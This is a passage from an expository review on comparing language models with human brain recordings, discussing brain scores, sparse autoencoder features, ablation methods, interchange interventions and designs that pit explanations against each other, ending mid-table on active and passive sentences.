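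Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, tried to identify the features that explain the score. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of about 32,000. Researchers can often tell what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most. In this version, the first features must roughly describe the hidden state on their own, and later ones add detail. The brain data came from eight people who each heard 200 sentences three times in a high-resolution fMRI scanner.

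Tuckute and colleagues had already analysed these recordings in 2025. According to Lepori and colleagues, they found that two dimensions capture most of the variation in responses that generalises between people. One is how hard a sentence is to process, which depends on how rare and unexpected its words are. The other is how abstract its meaning is.

In the new analysis, a sentence's average surprisal predicted activity as well as the model's features did in voxels that responded to difficult sentences, but not in voxels tuned to concrete or abstract meaning. For example, in 156 of 160 voxels that responded more to abstract sentences, the regression selected a feature for places and scenery and gave it a negative weight. Another feature, for emotions and relationships, had a positive weight in 144 of them.

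The split also appeared between brain regions. In the middle frontal gyrus, part of the frontal lobe, the model's features added no significant predictive power to surprisal. They added the most in the temporal lobe, and Lepori and colleagues found similar differences in two other datasets. So in part of the frontal language network, surprisal, a single number per sentence, predicts brain responses about as well as thousands of numbers do. That single number hardly counts as shared content about what the sentence means. Its predictive success isn't good evidence of shared steps either, because unexpected sentences probably demand more work from any system that processes language.

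Most of the useful features came from the first 128 in the dictionary, or 0.4% of the total. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the brain shares the model's broad distinctions and not its fine-grained ones. Paris and Finn found that the directions that predict brain activity differ from the main directions of variance. Both findings could be true, despite their apparent conflict, if the brain shares only some of the model's broad features, and not the ones that vary most. The studies also used different models and recordings, and 200 sentences are too few to reveal many fine distinctions.

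### Pictures, languages and missing content

If a language model shares concepts with the brain, and not only features of words, it should predict regions that respond to a concept in other forms. In *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*, Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) used fMRI recordings of 17 people who saw 180 concepts, such as "bird", in three formats: in a sentence, in a cloud of related words and next to a picture. For each voxel, they correlated the 180 responses in each pair of formats and averaged the three correlations. A voxel scores high if, for example, it responds strongly to birds and weakly to art in every format.

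The 15 models tested, some of which also process images, better predicted the more consistent regions. Across 360 areas of the cortex, consistency correlated with the brain score at 0.79 for sentences and 0.74 for word clouds. In one region on the underside of the brain that is involved in vision, consistency still correlated with the brain score (0.33), but how strongly a voxel responded to language had almost no correlation with it (0.01).

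This is some of the best evidence that the match goes beyond language processing. But the pictures appeared with the concept's name, and the experimenters told participants to think about what the word meant, so a region could respond consistently because the person read the same word each time. Pictures without labels would be a cleaner test. Reliable voxels would also tend to have higher consistency and higher brain scores, although Ryskina and colleagues report that the overall trend remained when they adjusted for noise.

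Another prediction is that a model should match a listener best in the language it knows best. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* tested this with the recordings of 112 people hearing *The Little Prince*. LLaMA-2 and Baichuan2 have the same size and design, but about 90% of LLaMA-2's training text was English, while about 55% of Baichuan2's was Chinese. These are their brain scores as a share of the noise ceiling, with those of XLM-R, a model trained on many languages:

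| Model | English listeners | Mandarin listeners | French listeners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-2 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Baichuan2 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| XLM-R | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

A different laboratory recorded each language, so comparing scores across languages is risky. Within each language, however, both models were tested on the same recordings, so differences between laboratories can't explain why LLaMA-2 did better on English and Baichuan2 on Mandarin. Word rate can't easily explain it either, because the story's word rate is the same for both models. The scores therefore seem to depend on what the models have learned. But the main comparison rests on one pair of models, and the raw scores, up to 0.21, are several times higher than those Yang, He and colleagues got from the same recordings, and it is unclear why. Supporters of shared computation would also expect the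 same result, because a model that knows little Chinese would process Chinese badly.

If brain scores measure shared content, brain activity that models can't predict may point to content the models lack. Lepori and colleagues examined voxels that responded reliably to sentences but whose responses did not track the sentences' difficulty or concreteness. The features predicted many of these voxels poorly. The main exception was a group of 32 voxels that responded more strongly to sentences about people, including their relationships and actions. A wider search found more such voxels in five of the eight participants, and 80% of these voxels were in an area that research has linked to thinking about other people's minds.

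The model therefore has some of the social content that these voxels respond to. It is harder to say whether the remaining activity reflects knowledge that language models lack, such as how objects behave or what people intend. The brain may represent something the model doesn't, or it may represent the same thing in a form that a linear regression on these features misses.

### Grammar and the early plateau

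AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, asked which abilities a model acquires as its brain score rises. They tested eight Pythia models at 34 points in training, up to 300 billion tokens. They selected 128 units from each model that responded more to sentences than to a control condition, much as researchers locate the language network in a brain. They then used these units to predict activity in the brain's language network on held-out stories or topics.

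They distinguished two kinds of ability. Formal competence is knowledge of the rules of a language. Its tests use pairs such as "the keys are on the table" and "the keys is on the table", and check which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. Functional competence is the ability to use language to deal with the world. Its tests covered general knowledge and reasoning about social and physical situations.

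Brain scores peaked after about 2 to 8 billion training tokens, then levelled off or fell. Formal competence levelled off at around 4 billion tokens, while functional competence kept improving. AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that the language network mainly represents the structure of language, and that other parts of the brain handle world knowledge and reasoning. They also found that the link between next-word prediction and brain scores faded once models predicted words better than people do.

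This timing doesn't show that grammar causes the match. Anything a model learns in the first few billion tokens, including the basic meanings of common words, would follow the same curve. Untrained models also reached about half the score of trained ones. Hadidi and colleagues found that much of that may come from position and length.

Cheng and colleagues got a different curve from a Pythia model of the same size as the largest that AlKhamissi and colleagues tested. The earliest stage they examined was 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, or about 2 billion of 300 billion tokens. Their scores rose with further training, whereas those of AlKhamissi and colleagues were already close to their peak by that stage. Cheng and colleagues averaged over the whole cortex and had 20 hours of fMRI per person. Perhaps models learn the content carried by the language network early and the world knowledge carried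 by other regions later. The difference in the amount of brain data could also explain the result.

### What the content account leaves open

If models and brains shared only word meanings, it would be a coincidence that brain scores plateau early, when models have learned grammar. The experiment with altered sentences mostly supports the idea that they share only word meanings, though word order still accounted for up to a quarter of the score. Sentence structure is also content, and a model and a brain can both contain information about who did what to whom without having worked it out in the same way. A broader account, in which they share some information about both words and structure, therefore fits the evidence better. It is also harder to refute, because almost anything a hidden state contains counts as information about the sentence.

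A more basic objection is that abstraction is itself a computation. Cheng and colleagues argue that models and brains resemble each other because both turn words into abstract features. Two systems that do this share at least part of an input-output function. Brain activity also matches the models' middle layers, so the resemblance includes an intermediate result and not just the final answer, like the two cash registers showing the same subtotal.

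But two machines can share a subtotal without having reached it the same way. Likewise, models with very different designs and training tasks can acquire the same abstract features. Of the three speech models in the study by Cheng and colleagues, two learned to fill in hidden stretches of speech and the third learned to transcribe it. In two of the three, intrinsic dimensionality still followed the fMRI scores closely. This makes a shared training objective a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out that models and brains build the features in similar steps.

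Nearly all these results rely on linear regression, which can miss content that one system holds in a nonlinear form, as with the two XOR networks. A low score is therefore weak evidence that content is missing. The regression also uses only the hidden states, not the steps that produced them. The content account is bound to do well on brain scores because they measure shared linear content.

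## Removing parts of the model

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from intact models. Researchers can also remove part of a model, run the same words through the rest and measure how far the brain score falls. Two separate models usually differ in many ways, but a model with a part removed differs from the original only in that part and whatever depended on it.

The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* describes a successful use of this method to study why language models trained only on text can predict activity in the auditory cortex. Words with more letters usually have more speech sounds, so the models' information about word length could explain these predictions. When the researchers located that information in a text model and disrupted it, the model could no longer predict activity in the auditory cortex. Similarly, *Speech language models lack important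 brain-relevant semantics* (2023) found that removing information about the number of words lowered prediction scores in the early auditory cortex by more than 25%.

In this case, the question was whether the score depended on word length, which is a question about content. It is harder to use ablation to find out whether models and brains share computational steps.

### Kinds of ablation

The simplest method is to set some units (single numbers in the hidden state) to zero. Zero may be an unusual value for a unit, so some researchers use the unit's average over a large body of text instead.

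Zeroing one unit can make important information look unimportant, because models often spread the same information over many units. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a language model with a unit that distinguishes function words from content words. Removing that unit's output changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats, equivalent to a change of about 0.1% in the right word's probability. Other units carried the same distinction. The study recommends removing directions, which are weighted combinations of units, instead of single units.

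To remove a direction from a hidden state h, researchers subtract the part of h that lies along it:

h' = (I − P)h

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves h as it is, and P projects h onto the direction. If u is a vector of length 1 pointing that way, P = uuᵀ. Suppose a hidden state has only two units, and 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second gives a word's rarity. Then u = (0.6, 0.8), and two invented words give:

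| | Word 1 | Rarity reading | Word 2 | Rarity reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original state | (2, 1) | 2 | (1, 3) | 3 |
| First unit set to zero | (0, 1) | 0.8 | (0, 3) | 2.4 |
| Direction projected out | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0 |

The rarer word still has the higher reading when the first unit is set to zero. Projection makes the reading 0 for every word, but the two words' remaining states still differ. If rare words tend to end up near (−0.8, 0.6) after projection and common ones near (0.8, −0.6), a new regression can recover rarity from these states.

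To reduce a model's information about word rarity by residualisation, researchers use linear regression to predict each unit's activation from rarity, then subtract the predictions. In the data used for the regression, no weighted sum of the resulting activations correlates with rarity. A nonlinear formula might still recover rarity from them. The subtraction also removes part of the signal for properties that correlate with rarity, such as word length.

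Researchers can also reset the context instead of editing the hidden states, for example by giving the model each sentence without the ones before it. This removes everything the earlier sentences contributed, including the topic and who "she" refers to, so it can't isolate the effect of any one of these. They can also set some of the model's weights to zero, which changes how the model processes every word.

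The effect of an ablation also depends on its location. If researchers ablate the layer used in the regression, they change only the regression's input. If they ablate an earlier layer, the later layers compute from the altered numbers and may recover the missing information from other tokens or spread the damage.

### Whether to refit the regression

After an ablation, researchers can predict brain activity with the regression they fitted to the intact model or fit a new one to the ablated model. If the old regression's predictions get worse, that particular regression relied on what they removed. If predictions are worse even with a new regression, the hidden states have lost brain-relevant information, at least in linearly readable form.

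Removing part of a model can give very different results depending on whether researchers keep the original regression or refit it. In an invented example, a voxel's response is s + m, where s is a word's surprisal and m is one aspect of its meaning. These are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The model has one unit for s, one for m, and a third that holds a copy of s at a tenth of the strength. Ridge regression penalises large weights, so it relies almost entirely on the stronger copy of s. If researchers zero that unit and keep the regression, its predictions follow only m and the score drops from 1 to 0.71. If they refit, the new regression can multiply the weaker copy by ten, and the score returns to nearly 1.

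Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, refitted their regression after ablating GPT2-XL. They used sparse autoencoders to turn its hidden states into thousands of features, which GPT-4 then sorted into types, with two people checking a sample. The brain data came from eight people listening to 27 stories, with whole stories held out. In one of the middle layers, the scores were:

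| Features available to the regression | Brain score |
| --- | --- |
| All features | 0.304 |
| Semantic features only | 0.285 |
| Semantic features replaced by their averages | 0.194 |
| A random set as large as the semantic set | 0.198 |

The semantic features alone recover 94% of the score, and removing them leaves 64%. These figures can both be right because the two groups of features overlap in what they predict. Either figure would be misleading on its own. The first, for example, would suggest that almost nothing else matters. The labels are also imperfect, since human annotators disagreed with GPT-4 on 11% of the features it had called semantic.

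A narrower ablation usually has a smaller effect. In their 2026 conference poster *Do LLMs Encode Human-Aligned Representations of Semantic Concreteness?*, Yao, Duan and colleagues zeroed the units that contributed most to predicting how concrete people find a concept, then refitted the regression. With Google's Gemma2-9B, the score in the angular gyrus, a region involved in word meaning, fell by 0.042, while zeroing random units raised it by 0.004. With Qwen3-8B, the targeted ablation lowered the score by 0.010 and the random one raised it by 0.032. The random ablation changed Qwen's score about three times as much as the targeted one, so the small fall may be noise.

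### Deleting 1% of the weights

Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, made much larger cuts. They used six models with about 7 to 14 billion parameters and the *Little Prince* recordings in English, Mandarin and French. To find the weights that matter for a language, they trained each model further on novels in that language and computed, for every weight θ,

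importance = |θ| × Σ |∂L/∂θ|

where L is the model's error in predicting words and the sum runs over the training steps. A weight scores high if it is large and if small changes to it would strongly affect the error. Cui and colleagues added up the scores for the three languages and deleted the top 1% of weights in each component of each layer. They call these weights the shared core.

Deleting the core reduced the whole-brain score by 60% on average. It also destroyed the models' ability to use language. Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Giving every token in its vocabulary the same probability would produce a perplexity of about 150,000, so the damaged model predicted text far worse than chance. Simple classifiers could also recover less information about sentence length and grammar from the hidden states.

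A fall in the brain score is unsurprising after that much damage. Cui and colleagues acknowledge this but give two reasons to think that general damage isn't the whole explanation. First, they also compared deleting the core with deleting random weights, but this control matches the number of deleted weights, not the harm to the model. Second, the losses were largest in the brain's language regions. The intact models already scored highest there, though, so cutting every voxel's score by the same percentage would produce a similar map.

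The damaged models kept about 40% of their brain scores. Even when a model can no longer predict the next word, its hidden states can carry information about which words came in, or how fast. So a substantial part of the score may not depend on the model's language ability.

Deleting weights specific to one language is more informative. Cui and colleagues ranked the weights by importance for English, French and Chinese, and chose those that ranked much higher for one language than for the other two. Deleting these weights did less harm to the model. In Mistral-8B, the brain score fell most for listeners whose native language matched the deleted weights. Deleting English or French weights also affected the scores of English and French listeners more than those of Chinese listeners, as expected given that English and French are more similar to each other than to Chinese.

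General damage can't easily explain this pattern, because it would lower the scores for all three groups. But a model with damaged English weights processes English differently and also represents English sentences less well, and either change could lower its score for English listeners. Cui and colleagues don't conclude that the brain runs a transformer's algorithm. They suggest deleting different fractions of the weights and comparing deletions that impair word prediction equally.

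### Units that respond to language

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) used the test that locates the language network in a brain to choose which units to remove from language models. They gave the models 240 sentences and 240 strings of nonsense words, and selected the units that most reliably responded more strongly to the sentences.

They then zeroed these units in ten models. Removing 0.125% of all units clearly lowered performance on tests of grammar and language understanding, while removing the same number of random units had little effect. With 1% removed, the models could no longer complete "The quick brown fox". Mistral-7B continued it with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", but still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" when a random 1% of units was removed instead.

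In a separate analysis of the intact models, small sets of these language units predicted activity in the brain's language network better than equally small random sets did. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that models and brains may therefore share computations as well as representations. But they tested how ablation affected performance on language tasks, not brain scores. The two results show that the same units contribute to the model's language performance and predict brain activity, which would also be true if the units just held information that both systems need.

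Random units are also a weak control, since units that respond strongly to sentences may be more active in general, and zeroing an active unit changes the model more. *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (2026) uses a stricter control in models that also process images and sound. For each of about 100 brain-aligned features, it picks a control feature that is active about as often and as strongly. The match was still imperfect, because the researchers matched average activity over each brain scan, but the ablation acts on single tokens, where the control features were less active.

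### Lowering the brain score without harming word prediction

If an ablation lowers a model's brain score but leaves its word prediction intact, general damage to the model can't explain the drop. Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, trained versions of BERT, GPT-2 and a small Llama model to predict words well and brain activity badly. The brain recordings came from people reading a *Harry Potter* chapter or stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*.

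They attached a second output to each model, which learned to predict brain activity from the last layer's hidden states. They reversed the training signal that this output sent back to the rest of the model, so the output kept learning to predict brain activity while the hidden states changed to make this harder. The model also continued training to predict words. They trained a control model the same way but shuffled the order of the brain images, so there was no real link between words and brain activity to remove.

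Merlin and Toneva then fitted a new regression to each model's hidden states. They kept only the pairs of models where the brain score had fallen significantly but word prediction didn't differ significantly. For BERT and *Harry Potter*, this left six of the eight readers. They then trained small classifiers on the hidden states to test these pairs on more than 200 tasks about grammar, meaning and reasoning.

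The models with lower brain scores did worse on the tasks overall. The difference was significant for BERT and Llama but not quite for GPT-2 on *Harry Potter* (p = 0.055). GPT-2's results on the *Moth* stories were inconsistent because the training had removed less of its match with brain activity. Training models to match brain activity more closely, as Cheng and colleagues did with a speech model, improved task results compared with the control.

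Merlin and Toneva's classifiers, like the brain regression, test what the hidden states contain. The result therefore shows that much of the information that predicts brain activity is also about grammar and meaning, as the content account predicts. Merlin and Toneva draw a different conclusion, that a language model needs brain alignment to be competent at language.

The experiment also counts against a close link between brain scores and next-word prediction, because models that predicted words about equally well could have quite different brain scores. This isn't conclusive, since a difference in prediction can be real without being statistically significant. Merlin and Toneva also measured brain scores only at the last layer, so the earlier layers may still have matched the brain while the last layers learned to obscure the information.

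An earlier study by the same researchers, *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction* (2022), matched the damage to word prediction in another way. They trained a model further on part of the text that people had read in the scanner, then scrambled the word order of the input to both this model and the original. If scrambling harms word prediction equally in both models but harms the brain score more in one, the difference can't come from word prediction, nor from single words, since scrambling keeps them all. The researchers attribute it to information that depends on several words together.

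### Removing one quantity at a time

If the brain computes surprisal, removing surprisal from the model should lower its brain score more than removing other quantities. Jia tested this in *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension*, using recordings from electrodes inside the skull. The other quantities included changes in meaning from word to word, grammatical links between words, and phrase boundaries. L-PACT, Jia's stricter framework, includes a similar test.

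For each quantity m, Jia calculated how far the score fell after its removal, Δ_m, and subtracted the average fall for the others:

specificity = Δ_m − average Δ of the other quantities

If removing surprisal lowers the score by 0.05, and so does removing each of the others, the specificity is 0. This means the regression uses surprisal, but no more than it uses each of the others.

The score fell in 2,704 of 3,348 comparisons (81%), but the specificity never met Jia's criterion for identifying a computation. The falls are also hard to interpret. They averaged about 0.095, while the average correlation per participant in the study's main analysis was below 0.006 in every dataset. The two averages cover different selections of the data, but predictions this weak have little information to lose, so some of the falls may come from unstable regressions rather than from removing the quantity.

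Even a specific effect would not have shown how the brain arrives at surprisal, since a brain could produce a signal that follows surprisal without computing a probability.

### Removing a step also removes its result

Nearly all of these experiments have the same difficulty, because removing part of a model should make it predict brain activity less well whether the model and the brain share content or computation. Suppose a researcher disables the part of a cash register that adds the first two prices. The subtotal disappears too. If brain activity had tracked the subtotal, the register would now predict that activity less well, whether or not the brain had added the prices in the same order.

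Researchers could separate content from computation by removing a step from the model and supplying its result another way. In "hatch the secret plan", they could disable the attention heads that link "plan" to "hatch", then add to the hidden state for "plan" the fact that it is the object of "hatch", taken from a program that analyses grammar. If the brain score recovers fully, it depended on the grammatical fact and not on how the model found it. If it recovers only partly, the heads supplied something else that the brain also carries, which could be a trace of the step or further content. Copying back the heads' original output would not test this, because the regression would receive the same numbers as before and the score would have to recover.

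Researchers could also change the computation while keeping the content. They could train a second model to reproduce the hidden states of one layer in a transformer, but with a running summary of the text, as in Mamba, in place of attention. The two models would have the same brain score at that layer, whatever the brain does, but their earlier layers would differ. Recordings fast enough to follow the brain's intermediate states might then show which model's earlier layers match those states better.

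A double dissociation, which requires two ablations and two brain regions, would help to rule out general damage. Suppose that removing surprisal lowers the score by 0.10 in a frontal region and 0.01 in a temporal one, while removing word meanings lowers it by 0.02 in the frontal region and 0.09 in the temporal one. If the ablations had only made the model worse at everything, each would have lowered the score noticeably in both regions. Lepori and colleagues found a similar split between frontal and temporal regions, but without ablation.

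But a double dissociation can also arise because two regions carry different information. It would be evidence about computational steps only if the two ablations disrupted different steps while leaving the same information in the hidden states.

### Swapping states instead of removing them

Deleting part of a model can put it in a state that never occurs in normal use. An interchange intervention avoids much of this problem by replacing part of the model's state for one input with the corresponding part from another input.

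With the two cash registers, a researcher would replace each register's subtotal for 4, 7 and 9 with its subtotal for 2, 3 and 5, instead of setting it to zero. The running-total register would then print 5 + 9 = 14, and the other would print 4 + 8 = 12.

The same method works on language models. A model should predict "is" after "The key to the cabinets" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinets". Researchers can take the part of the hidden state that they think represents the subject's number in the second phrase and copy it into the hidden state for the first. If the prediction changes to "are" and little else changes, the model uses that part to predict the verb.

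Causal abstraction extends this test to a whole procedure. Researchers write down a simple algorithm and match each of its variables to a part of the network. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if every swap of those parts changes the network's output in the same way that swapping the matching variables would change the algorithm's output. The individual units don't have to resemble anything in the algorithm, so a model and a brain could both implement it in very different hardware. This makes causal abstraction a suitable standard for shared computation, but the evidence would have to include swaps in both systems.

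Few brain studies make these swaps, even in the model. Guo and colleagues note that the swaps need matched pairs of stimuli, which ordinary stories don't provide. In the brain, no one can replace a listener's response to one sentence with the response to another. Surgeons can pass current through electrodes in some patients, but the current affects many neurons at once and can't set them to a chosen pattern.

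Strokes and other injuries remove parts of the brain, but researchers can't choose which parts. AlKhamissi and colleagues cite patients with damage only to the language areas. These patients have severe problems with language but can largely still do arithmetic, reason and understand what other people believe. A language model without its language units can't do any task given in words. This difference may be partly because an examiner can show a patient numbers or pictures, while a text-only model receives everything as text.

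## Choosing stimuli on which the explanations disagree

Researchers can choose what a person reads or hears, although they can't set the person's brain to a chosen state. If two explanations predict different brain responses to a sentence, recording the response can rule one of them out. Such sentences are rare in the stories and podcasts that most studies have used.

### Why ordinary text rarely separates the explanations

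Meaning, predictability, grammar and position tend to vary together in ordinary text. Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, asked people to rate 1,000 varied sentences. Ratings of grammaticality and plausibility correlated at 0.74. Ratings of how easy a sentence was to picture and how much it concerned physical objects correlated at 0.75.

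Suppose that a text has 100 sentences, which divide as follows:

| | Concrete | Abstract |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predictable | 45 | 5 |
| Unpredictable | 5 | 45 |

A hypothetical brain region responds with 1 to every unpredictable sentence and 0 to every predictable one, whatever the sentence is about. In a set of 100 sentences, 90% of the abstract ones are unpredictable and 90% of the concrete ones are predictable. The region's average response is then 0.9 for abstract sentences and 0.1 for concrete ones, so it seems to represent abstract meaning. Only the ten sentences that are abstract and predictable or concrete and unpredictable show that it doesn't. With 25 sentences in each of the four combinations, both averages would be 0.5, and the false effect would disappear.

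A regression that includes both properties can still find the right answer in the uneven text, but it has to rely on those ten sentences. Because the two properties correlate at 0.8, researchers need 1/(1 − 0.8²), or about 2.8, times as many sentences to estimate the separate effects as precisely as they could with a balanced set. At a correlation of 0.95, they would need about ten times as many. They can also only include properties in the regression that they have thought of and can measure.

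### Sentences that drive or suppress the language network

Tuckute and colleagues used a language model to find sentences outside the usual range. Five people first read 1,000 six-word sentences during fMRI. The researchers averaged the responses to each sentence across the language network and the five people, then fitted a ridge regression to predict this average from GPT2-XL's hidden states. The regression scored 0.38 on held-out sentences, against a noise ceiling of 0.56.

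Next, they applied the regression to about 1.8 million sentences from large collections of text and picked the 250 with the highest predicted responses ("drive" sentences) and the 250 with the lowest ("suppress" sentences). Three new people read these mixed in with the original 1,000. Drive sentences, such as "Turin loves me not, nor will", produced a response 86% higher than the original sentences did. Suppress sentences, such as "We were sitting on the couch", produced a response 97.5% lower. The differences were smaller (13% higher and 57% lower) in four more people, who read each kind of sentence in separate blocks.

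The leaks that inflated the 2021 scores can't explain this result, because both the people and the chosen sentences were new. Sentence length can't explain it either, because every sentence had the same number of words. The predictions also worked for individual sentences, with a correlation of 0.43 out of a possible 0.62 or so, given the differences between people.

To find out what the driving sentences had in common, Tuckute and colleagues compared the responses with surprisal and with people's ratings of ten properties. More surprising sentences produced higher responses. Responses were highest for sentences that were moderately grammatical and plausible, and lower for near-nonsense and ordinary sentences. The researchers suggest that text has to resemble language enough to engage the brain's language network, and that once it does, the response grows with difficulty. Surprisal can't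 be the whole explanation, because it predicted the responses much less well than the model's hidden states did.

The experiment mainly tests prediction accuracy, under much harder conditions than usual. It also supports some shared content, but we can't learn much about which content from a single number per sentence. It doesn't test whether the model and the brain share computation. Someone who owns the cash register that adds the last two prices first could use it to choose baskets that make the running-total register print a very high or very low total. This would work perfectly even though the registers add in different orders. Tuckute and colleagues also say that their method requires the model and the brain to be similar only in their representations.

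### Turning a regression into a hypothesis in words

A regression on hidden states can find a driving sentence without revealing why it works. Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories*, developed a method that produces an explanation and then tests it. They started with regressions fitted to three people who had each listened to 20 hours of stories. For each chosen voxel, the method has four steps:

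1. Run a large catalogue of phrases of one to three words through the regression and keep those with the highest predicted responses.
2. Ask a language model to summarise what these phrases have in common, for example "food preparation".
3. Have the language model write a story in which each paragraph centres on one voxel's summary.
4. Scan the same person reading the story, and check whether the voxel responds more to its own paragraph than to the others.

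Of 51 voxels, 41 responded more to their own paragraphs; about 25 would have done so if the summaries had been useless. The average increase was 0.2 standard deviations, compared with an estimated maximum of 0.4 to 0.7 for most voxels. The method worked better for voxels where regressions based on two different language models agreed.

The method can also separate properties that usually occur together. Three brain regions respond to places, and paragraphs written to drive any one of them also drove the other two. The researchers then looked for text that would drive one region and suppress the others, for instance by including place names but leaving out directions. Place names selectively drove one region, and text about unappetising food selectively drove another, but the researchers found no text that was selective for the third.

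Antonello and colleagues found no text that drove one region of the language network while suppressing the rest, and concluded that its regions respond very similarly. But Lepori and colleagues found that surprisal was enough to predict responses in part of the frontal lobe but not in the temporal lobe. These results may be compatible. The summaries mostly describe topics, so the search could miss a region that differs from its neighbours in how it responds to difficulty but not in which topics it responds to most.

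Generative causal testing tests content, specifically what makes a brain region respond. By the last step, the hypothesis is an English phrase, and the hidden states that led to it no longer matter. A psychologist who had guessed "food preparation" could have run the same scan. A successful result therefore provides no evidence about how the brain or the model works out that a passage is about cooking. The phrase may also not be the best description of what the region responds to. One voxel's summary was "birthdays", but the researchers think the voxel more likely responds to something broader, such as social gatherings. To find out, they would need a story about other gatherings.

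### Sentences on which models disagree

Researchers can look for sentences on which two models make opposite predictions, rather than sentences that produce a strong response. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (Golan, Siegelman and colleagues, 2022) did this with nine models. Two only counted sequences of two or three words, two were recurrent networks and five were transformers. In the study, 100 English speakers saw pairs of sentences online and chose the one they would be more likely to encounter. The study did not include brain recordings.

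The nine models, including crude word counters and GPT-2, predicted people's choices between random pairs of eight-word Reddit sentences about equally well, because they tended to rate the same sentence higher. The researchers then searched for pairs on which two models disagreed. For example, GPT-2 gave "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him" a higher probability than "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand". ELECTRA, another transformer, rated the sentence about rust higher, and all ten people who saw the pair chose it. On such pairs, GPT-2 and a relative of BERT predicted people's choices best, and the two-word counter predicted them worst.

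Golan and colleagues also made new sentences by replacing words one at a time, so that one model assigned the sentence a lower probability and another model did not. For example, they changed "Luke has a ton of experience with winning" to "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys", which greatly lowered the probability from GPT-2 but not from ELECTRA. On pairs of these artificial sentences, the weakest models matched people's choices less often than chance. GPT-2 again did well, but when people chose between a natural sentence and an altered version that GPT-2 rated at least as probable, they usually preferred the natural one.

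The study tests whether models and people have the same input-output function for one task, judging how likely a sentence is. Even the best model's function differs from people's. The study doesn't test what models or people represent internally. The same approach would work with brain recordings, using sentences for which regressions on two models predict different responses. This might help with the problem Avitan and Golan found in vision, where flexible fitting made different models hard to tell apart. Researchers would have to fix both regressions before recording, since refitting them to the new responses could make their predictions agree again.

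Hosseini and colleagues (2024) divided stimuli into those that many models represent similarly and those that they represent differently, according to *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026). The stimuli on which models disagreed most were also those on which models and brains diverged. This supports shared content, since the brain seems to share what the models have in common. But the low-agreement stimuli may just be odd sentences that every model represents badly. And because the comparison pools the models, it can't show which model's procedure is closer to the brain's.

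*Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* also points out that the field lacks a stable measure of agreement for a single stimulus. In an analysis based on distances between sentences, for example, the result for each sentence depends on the rest of the set. Two models may place a sentence about poodles similarly relative to sentences about banking, but differently relative to sentences about other dogs.

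### Sentences with a planted error

Another approach is to write sentences that are identical except for one deliberate change. *SIGNAL* (Komissarenko, Voloshina and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of 600 Russian sentences, consisting of 150 ordinary sentences and three faulty versions of each. One ordinary sentence means "The parties signed an agreement". The version with an error of meaning replaces "agreement" with "childhood", the version with an error of grammar gives "agreement" the wrong case ending, and the third version has both errors. The researchers balanced word length and frequency across sentence structures and kept only sentences whose errors at least 75% of raters identified correctly.

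Twenty-one people read the sentences word by word while their EEG was recorded. Researchers often look for two responses in EEG recordings. The N400 is a negative wave that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word and is larger when the word's meaning doesn't fit. The P600 is a positive wave at around 600 milliseconds that researchers associate with grammatical errors and unexpected structures. Errors of meaning changed the EEG more than errors of grammar did. Errors of meaning were also easier to detect in the hidden states of ruBERT, a Russian version of BERT. ruBERT's middle and later layers distinguished the four kinds of sentence best.

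This parallel is about content, because it shows only that both systems register the errors. Komissarenko and colleagues built the dataset for future comparisons and didn't predict the EEG from ruBERT. The dataset is limited as a test of computational steps, because the next word or symbol appeared after half a second and partly masked the P600. The EEG differences between faulty and ordinary sentences also peaked at nearly the same time for both kinds of error (453 milliseconds for meaning and 436 for grammar), so there is little difference in timing to compare with the order of the model's layers.

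*Distinct social-linguistic processing between humans and large audio-language models* (2025) compared EEG responses with surprisal from Qwen2-Audio, a model that processes speech. Surprisal predicted the response between 300 and 600 milliseconds (an effect of −0.50, with a standard error of 0.16), but not significantly between 600 and 1,000 (−0.22, with a standard error of 0.18). The two estimates differ by 0.28, with a standard error of about 0.24 if they are independent, so the effect of surprisal may not have changed between the two periods. The results therefore don't clearly support Timkey's finding that surprisal explains early difficulty but not later rereading.

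*Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)* (2025) controls the rhythm of the sentences instead. In frequency tagging, all phrases are the same length, as are all sentences, so a signal that follows phrases repeats at one fixed rate and a signal that follows sentences repeats at a slower one. The study found both kinds of signal in language models and in the brain. From the auditory cortex towards the inferior frontal gyrus, recording channels that followed phrases became rarer and those that followed sentences became more common. This is again evidence about content, but it isn't conclusive, because a signal that only follows verbs also repeats at the sentence rate if every sentence has its verb in the same place.

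### A two-by-two design

None of these studies keeps the meaning of a sentence the same while changing the steps that lead to it. The contrast between active and passive sentences comes close. Four sentences about a nurse and a doctor are enough to vary meaning and processing separately:

| | The nurse gives thanks | The doctor gives thanks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active | The nurse thanked the doctor. | The doctor thanked the nurse. |
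| Passive | The doctor was thanked by the nurse. | The nurse was thanked by the doctor. |

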